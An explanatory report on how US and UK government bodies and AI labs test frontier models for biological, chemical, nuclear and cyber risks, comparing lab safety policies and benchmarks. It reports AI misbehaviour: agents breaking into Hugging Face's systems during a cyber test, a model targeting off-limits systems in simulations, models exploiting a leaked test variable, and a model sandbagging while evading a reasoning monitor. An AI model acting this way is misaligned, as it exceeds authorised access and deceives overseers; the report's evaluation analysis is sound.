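# Government national security testing of AI models with the labs' own evaluation frameworks

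## What is an evaluation framework, and which government bodies test AI models?

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or break into computer networks. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Governments now test the same models for the same dangers, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies, which people in the field call labs. In the United States, the main office for this work is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

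Suppose a lab has spent months developing test questions, software and rules for interpreting the results, and has used them to test whether its new model can help with weapons and hacking. If a government wants its own answer, whether it can use the lab's work or must build its own depends on the part. Each part does a different job, and a government can use one without the others.

### One test, four layers

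An evaluation framework is everything a lab or government uses to judge a model. It has four layers: the written policy with its thresholds, the test tasks, the software and methods used to run them, and the rule that turns results into a decision. Some labs use "framework" to mean only the policy, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. An invented cyber test, with invented numbers, shows how the four layers fit together.

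Under the lab's policy, if a model can take over a mid-sized company's network with no human help, the lab must add safeguards or hold the model back. A level of ability that triggers these steps is called a capability threshold. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. The threshold describes an ability but doesn't include a test for it, so somebody has to work out what would count as evidence that a model has it.

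The lab's security team therefore builds a task on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can carry out a long attack without harming anyone. This range has 30 machines, and an attacker must take 12 steps to get from an employee's laptop to the administrator account that controls the network. A skilled professional needs about 15 hours to complete them.

Biology and chemistry tasks are designed differently because testers don't want anyone to produce a real weapon. They often measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Testers might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the same laboratory procedure, give only one group the model, and compare the plans.

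In any of these fields, a task is much less useful as a test if its answers were in the model's training data. Testers can guard against this with a held-out test, whose questions they keep from developers. NIST began a programme based on this principle in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models in selected areas on exclusive data.

Next the team connects the model to the range using a harness, software that gives a model its tasks, tools and budget and records what it does. The model gets a command line, a standard set of hacking programs and 20 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). The team then spends two weeks on elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training.

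The team must also choose which version of the model to test. The version for customers may refuse to attack anything, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to carry out the attack. So the team uses a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of its safeguards removed. This version takes over the network in 6 of 20 attempts.

The policy contains no such number, so a decision rule has to link the test result to the policy's threshold. Suppose a lab decides in advance that success in a quarter of attempts counts as reaching the threshold. If the model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%, the lab must add safeguards before release. But with only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. A lab that required the bottom of the interval to exceed 25% would conclude from the same evidence that the model had not reached the threshold. A more cautious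 lab that acted whenever the top of the interval exceeded 25% would add safeguards after as few as 2 successes in 20.

### What "using the same framework" can mean

Government officials might adopt the lab's threshold word for word but build their own range with a better-defended network. If the model never got past the ninth step there, they would conclude that it falls short of the threshold, even though the lab applied the same policy and concluded that the model meets it.

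Suppose instead that the lab gives officials its range, and they run it with their own harness, a budget of 5 million tokens and one day of prompting. The model succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts. For the same model on the same task, the lab's report shows a 30% success rate and the officials' report shows 5%. Anyone who compares the two may well take this for a disagreement about the model.

A lab can also share only its harness. An intelligence agency could then run this tested software on secret tasks without revealing them to the lab.

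Finally, officials might accept all of the lab's results and disagree only with its decision rule, possibly with good reason. An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A model well under the lab's one-in-four threshold could therefore still worry the people who defend government networks.

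In the United States, some layers of an evaluation framework have already been shared without the others. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a private company, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark is meant to help agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, so agencies that use one still have to decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance and what score should alarm them.

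Test results can also have little effect on the government's decision. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Government testers seem to have examined the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributed to a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president. That account relies partly on unnamed sources. If it is right, the government had its own tasks, harness and results, but no rule linking them to the decision.

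### The government bodies

The NIST office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. The centre convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, through which experts from other agencies give regular feedback.

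The centre is small for its duties. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to Transformer, the British body has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer's funding ratio is probably lower because it added a $10 million loan, spread over two years, to the American centre's funding.

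The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, defends the government's most sensitive networks and leads classified cyber testing. Its outgoing director, General Paul Nakasone, announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of an existing unit that works with industry to protect defence contractors. The Associated Press's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) linked the new centre to the growing use of AI in defence and intelligence systems. By October 2026 the centre was called the Super Intelligence Security Center and had joined CAISSI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in writing guidance for labs whose models break out of their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov. The NSA is also reorganising around new mission centres, including one for AI, and expects to finish in January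 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

CAISI's mandate does not include nuclear weapons among its examples of risks. Nuclear weapons expertise lies with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. US law keeps weapon design information secret, so a private lab cannot write a realistic nuclear test or grade the answers without help from people with security clearances.

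In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the government. It has no regulatory powers, but Transformer judged it more influential in the UK than CAISI is in the United States, because it feeds into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the reports they published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This comparison is suggestive, but it includes only the findings the two companies chose to credit publicly.

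The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, a binding law. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine the company behind it, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend on the labs' consent.

### How the American arrangement came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the AI Safety Institute to that order. In August 2024 the institute reached its first agreements with labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies promised it access to their major new models before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about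 the tests.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported the change, which removed "safety" from the institute's name. Lutnick criticized the earlier approach in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the duties he listed in the same statement included voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

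On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms. All five labs take part voluntarily. On the day of the announcement, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June 2026. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that agencies set through a classified benchmarking process. The definition does not include biological or chemical capabilities. Developers may give the government early access to covered models, and one clause bars reading the order as a licensing requirement.

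The order also gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models are covered, which Lawfare observed the civilian programme never had. Other agencies consult NIST on the benchmarking. About a week after the order, a news outlet reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

The voluntary arrangements that the order called for were ready in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the text, and a month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers. In these reports, "framework" means the government's arrangement with developers for access and review, not a lab's evaluation framework. The government's arrangement may or may not contain all four layers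 of an evaluation framework.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. The order's definition covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers, by contrast, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. By the end of October, CAISI had become CAISSI. Its published duties match those Lutnick listed in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

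## What do the labs' own frameworks require before a model is released?

The labs test the same models as the government bodies, but under their own written policies. These policies rest on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which require the company to bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. In the policies in force in December 2026, the company itself decides whether its model has exceeded that level, and usually also whether the safeguards are good enough.

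### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the reports developers publish with their models, giving test results and safety decisions). The other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The policy has no threshold for nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyberattacks.

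A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, from designing the agent through to releasing it. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

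Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states with their chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons programmes. The current weapons thresholds don't mention states or nuclear weapons.

At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and controls against theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to more uses and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

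The policy also lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which goes considerably further than these plans. For CB-2, this probably means security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

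Even if that is true, little in the policy would stop a release because of weapons risks. Anthropic promises to delay only models that cross the automated-research threshold, and only under certain conditions, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. A model could cross the CB-2 threshold without triggering any promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

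The rules on when to test have also loosened. Version 2.0, from October 2024, called for a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

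The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required if the trust asks for it, or if a model is past the automated-research threshold and the report covering it is heavily redacted.

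### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

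In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human help.

In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Without human guidance, a Critical model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them (zero-day exploits), or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

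OpenAI classes nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category", with no High or Critical level, rather than a tracked category. This is because a tracked danger must be measurable, among other criteria, and OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a model could help someone develop these weapons, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

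OpenAI's framework requires testing for every frontier model the company plans to release, for internal agents that are a substantial advance, and for changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them, ask for deeper study or recommend safeguards. Company leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

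The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind this work in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for that level. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than that developer.

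On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI's September system card for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, still used the cyber threshold from April 2025. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release. The 2025 thresholds therefore still seem to be in force.

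### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Version 3.0, from September 2025, set one level for all CBRN weapons, which a model reached if it could give actors with low to medium resources help that added expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level used the same measure of harm for help with high-impact attacks.

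Google DeepMind staff run early-warning evaluations, meant to catch a model before it reaches a capability level set out in the company's framework. They then make a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these levels and a tougher security standard, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

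Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyber, chemical and biological threats. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, Meta stops developing it. If a model would significantly help bring about such a scenario without uniquely enabling it, Meta delays release until it has reduced the risk. Microsoft's framework of the same month also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Under one limit in xAI's policy of August 2025, its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This limit measures safeguards, so a model could meet it no matter how dangerous its underlying abilities are.

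*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers 12 companies. METR found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all include conditions for halting development, a commitment to elicitation and a testing schedule. It does not list xAI under any of these three elements, but it does list xAI as having provisions on accountability and on updating its policy.

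### Where similar thresholds differ

The table compares the three most detailed policies. The Google DeepMind column follows the wording of version 3.0.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical: known weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
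| Biological and chemical: new weapons or full automation | CB-2: stands in for a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team, compared with the best AI of 2023 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a new threat, or makes a regulated or new one with no human help | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological | No threshold | Research Category, with no High or Critical level | Same level as biological and chemical |
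| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic's CB-1 closely resembles OpenAI's High level, since both concern a person with basic training and a known kind of weapon, but their baselines may differ. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a new model could reach High even if it were no more useful than last year's. Anthropic gives no baseline year for CB-1. If its testers compared the same model with everything available today, including older chatbots, they would find less uplift.

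The two companies' upper biological thresholds describe different events. OpenAI would have to call a model Critical if it could direct laboratory robots to make a known, regulated virus with nobody supervising. The same model would not necessarily reach CB-2, which requires a new weapon. So if both companies report that their models are below these thresholds, they have not reported the same finding.

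The gap is even wider for cyber. The US government uses only a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is "covered", while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic can still test for these abilities and restrict a model because of them, but its policy doesn't specify what must happen based on the results.

### Claude Opus 5.5: one threshold reached, the other not

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

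The CB-1 half of this verdict is easier to make because it commits Anthropic to maintaining protections it already runs. If Anthropic has overestimated the model, the mistake does the company fairly little harm. It mainly affects biologists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block.

CB-2 is much harder to judge because no one can run the decisive experiment of having a well-funded team build a pandemic weapon with the model's help. Anthropic has to reason from safer tests. Even if a model outscored leading specialists on questions about designing an agent, Anthropic would still have to decide whether the model could also replace a specialist in the other steps CB-2 covers, including checking that the agent works, formulating it and spreading it.

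In its footnotes, Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of how many such specialists exist. If the example were "thousands", less rare expertise would count and a weaker model might qualify. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so Anthropic must also estimate what the same team could have done with those models.

None of this depends on a score fixed in advance. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious. In its current policy, it acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Anthropic also revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026, four months before the Opus 5.5 verdict, so any "not reached" finding from before the revision was based on a slightly different standard.

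This approach lets experts consider evidence that no test designer foresaw. But even outsiders with all of Anthropic's scores could check the verdict only by repeating the judgement themselves.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cyber

OpenAI reached the opposite decision on Astra. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first model it had placed there.

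The first evidence came from a benchmark of known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

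Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. Against the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive, but the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. The examples OpenAI described in detail come from browser software and one operating system, so the company had to judge that the skill would carry over to other targets. That judgment seems reasonable and was the cautious choice, but a stricter reader could have asked for exploits in power-grid controllers or banking systems first.

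OpenAI's next step also depended on how it read its own rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. By the time of the Astra decision, it had announced an update but not published it.

OpenAI had slowed down, though. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. One could call that work a breach of the promised halt, but OpenAI could reply that it had not yet declared the model Critical and that the new controls were the safeguards the clause calls for. The framework doesn't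 make clear which reading is right.

OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When tested with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards also include filters in addition to these refusals. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

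Both results are clear improvements, but the framework sets no pass mark for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized this when the framework came out. It argued that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment", and it singled out the cyber thresholds as a concern.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

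In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical, a split result much like Anthropic's for Opus 5.5. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, but on one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, so as not to underestimate a model. That test asked about hands-on laboratory knowledge and had a threshold of 80%. Astra refused many of the questions, and counting those refusals as correct raised its score from 63% to 90%.

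No result on four tests for the Critical level crossed the test's threshold. OpenAI set three of those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that each number was difficult to choose.

A low score is also weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by Astra. There is no sign that Astra underperformed deliberately in the biology tests, but the "not Critical" verdict rests on the assumption that it did not.

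### Which laws require these policies?

Until recently, a lab could withdraw its policy at any time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar requirement from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act.

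None of the three sets a capability threshold. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own thresholds and must describe them. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) but leaves each signatory to define its own tiers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This is far below the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but fall short of OpenAI's.

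The companies have dealt with such mismatches by writing additional documents. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework's risk tiers follow the EU's four categories, so they include CBRN as a whole, although the Preparedness Framework has no nuclear threshold. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator who wants to know when a lab would hold back a model may therefore have to read two frameworks from the same company with different categories.

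## Which tests do the labs use for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber capabilities?

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would give "meaningful help to novices", so each lab runs several tests and uses the results to argue whether it would. The quickest tests are lists of questions that a model can finish in an afternoon. In the most realistic ones, people attempt tasks in a laboratory and testers count how many succeed. Labs run the quick tests on nearly every major model but rarely run the slow ones, so most of the numbers in a system card come from tests that barely resemble a real attack.

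### Question sets

A question set is an exam with an answer key. Specialists may need months to write one, but running it on a new model takes little more than computing time, and software can mark the answers. It measures knowledge, so when a model names the right fix for a failed experiment, testers still don't know whether a beginner could carry out that fix.

Two well-known public question sets date from 2024. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), by Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous facts rather than the facts themselves, which would be hazardous to publish. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has more than 2,400 questions on ordinary biology research, such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding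 the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Both sets have been online long enough that their answers may have leaked into training data.

OpenAI still uses part of LAB-Bench in altered form. It removed the answer choices from 108 protocol questions, so the model has to write what went wrong. It also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct. That is about as good as a typical expert but below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

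### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a model that judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time would get the whole question right only about 53% of the time.

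SecureBio and its collaborators introduced the test in April 2025. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, while the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 48%, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. In September 2026, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

OpenAI's indicative threshold for the VCT is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts. Since o3 had already passed that level in spring 2025, another record score adds little to the case for rating a model High. The test is still useful for ranking models, but scores depend on how testers handle refusals. When OpenAI ran the VCT on Astra, the model scored 56% from its answers alone and 63% when refusals counted as correct. SecureBio's 57.8% comes from a pre-release version and leaves out the questions the model refused.

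Excluding refused questions can inflate a model's score. In an earlier pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the model it was testing on its question sets about human pathogens and molecular biology. But those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so their scores cover only the ones they answered, which may have been easier.

The human baseline has also changed. In 2025 OpenAI described SecureBio's virology set as 350 questions with an average human score of 40%. A year later it gave the figures as 322 questions and 22.1%. Stricter scoring is the most likely reason, since virologists' skill is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

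### Written answers marked against a rubric

Some tests ask the model to write its own diagnosis or plan, so it can't find the answer by eliminating alternatives. Experts or another model mark the text against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer contains. These tests cost more than question sets because specialists have to write the rubric and check the marking. The written answers are closer to the advice a novice would want, but the tests don't measure whether anyone could follow it.

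To build the TroubleshootingBench test, OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure, for a total of 156. The 80th-percentile score among 12 other experts was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI said the test might be close to saturation, meaning that top models score too high for the results to be very informative. It was still using the test on 30 October, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model.

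Astra therefore beat the expert level on unpublished procedures but missed it on the published ones from LAB-Bench, which one would expect to be easier for a model trained on internet text. The two levels were set by different experts, which may partly explain the result.

Rubrics can also reward things that don't matter to an attacker, such as a good report. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model searches software for flaws and earns points for the flaws it finds, a working demonstration and a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist security model, scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

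Biology tests can overstate a model's ability. On a SecureBio task about evading the screening of DNA orders, a version of Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria, but SecureBio's experts reviewed it and doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice.

### Agent tasks in biology

In an agent task, testers give the model data and software tools and grade what it produces. OpenAI uses one that Dyno Therapeutics developed around AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with laboratory measurements of how well each one packages its contents, and must predict the results for 1,100 more.

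The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and around 0 if it guesses. A simple method based on an existing protein model scores 0.288, and OpenAI's indicative threshold is 0.6. Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra has far stronger cyber skills.

In September 2026 OpenAI added three tests based on unpublished experiments, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. They cover protein function, the entry of viruses into cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Astra fell well short of the threshold on all three. These tests are expensive to replace because new ones require new laboratory work.

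Their connection to weapons is also indirect. Predicting how a well-studied human protein behaves is a much narrower task than designing a pathogen. OpenAI argues that a model that does poorly at the first may therefore have limited ability at the second. That's reasonable, but doing well at the first wouldn't show that a model can design a pathogen, so OpenAI would face a harder decision about a model that crossed one of these thresholds than it did about Astra.

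Agent tasks can also fail for technical reasons. One older OpenAI test gave the model five proteins, only one of which would bind to a target, without telling it how many were right. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a variable in the software whose name included "single_true". The released version of Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random should have been right about a fifth of the time. The score probably reflected the set-up more than Astra's grasp of biology, and OpenAI retired the test.

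SecureBio's agent tasks are closer to ordinary research. In one, the model being tested reads published papers about biological AI models and tries to rebuild them without help. A version of Astra with reduced safeguards reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, a specialist works with the model directly, follows up on weak answers and judges whether its help would matter to someone trying to build a weapon. The term also covers attempts to break a model's safeguards, which is a separate task. An expert may notice something that no answer key covers. But the method takes days of work from specialists, who are scarce, two experts may disagree, and nobody can repeat the conversation exactly with a later model.

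Anthropic uses both human-run and automated tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts human-run evaluations of biological and chemical risk before the automated ones. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company's account of a later exercise with teams of experts.

The findings often describe weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did not improve on several failings in Mythos 5.1 that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. Because a good specialist does more than answer questions, such findings are probably better evidence than another exam score of whether a model could replace a top specialist. They are also harder to check. In June Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those on earlier models.

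### Controlled trials

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. If the testers randomly assign people to work with the model or with only the internet, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

In cheaper trials, participants only write a plan. Anthropic ran trials of this kind for its 2025 *System card* on Claude Opus 4, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Partly because of this, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for its ASL-3 protections.

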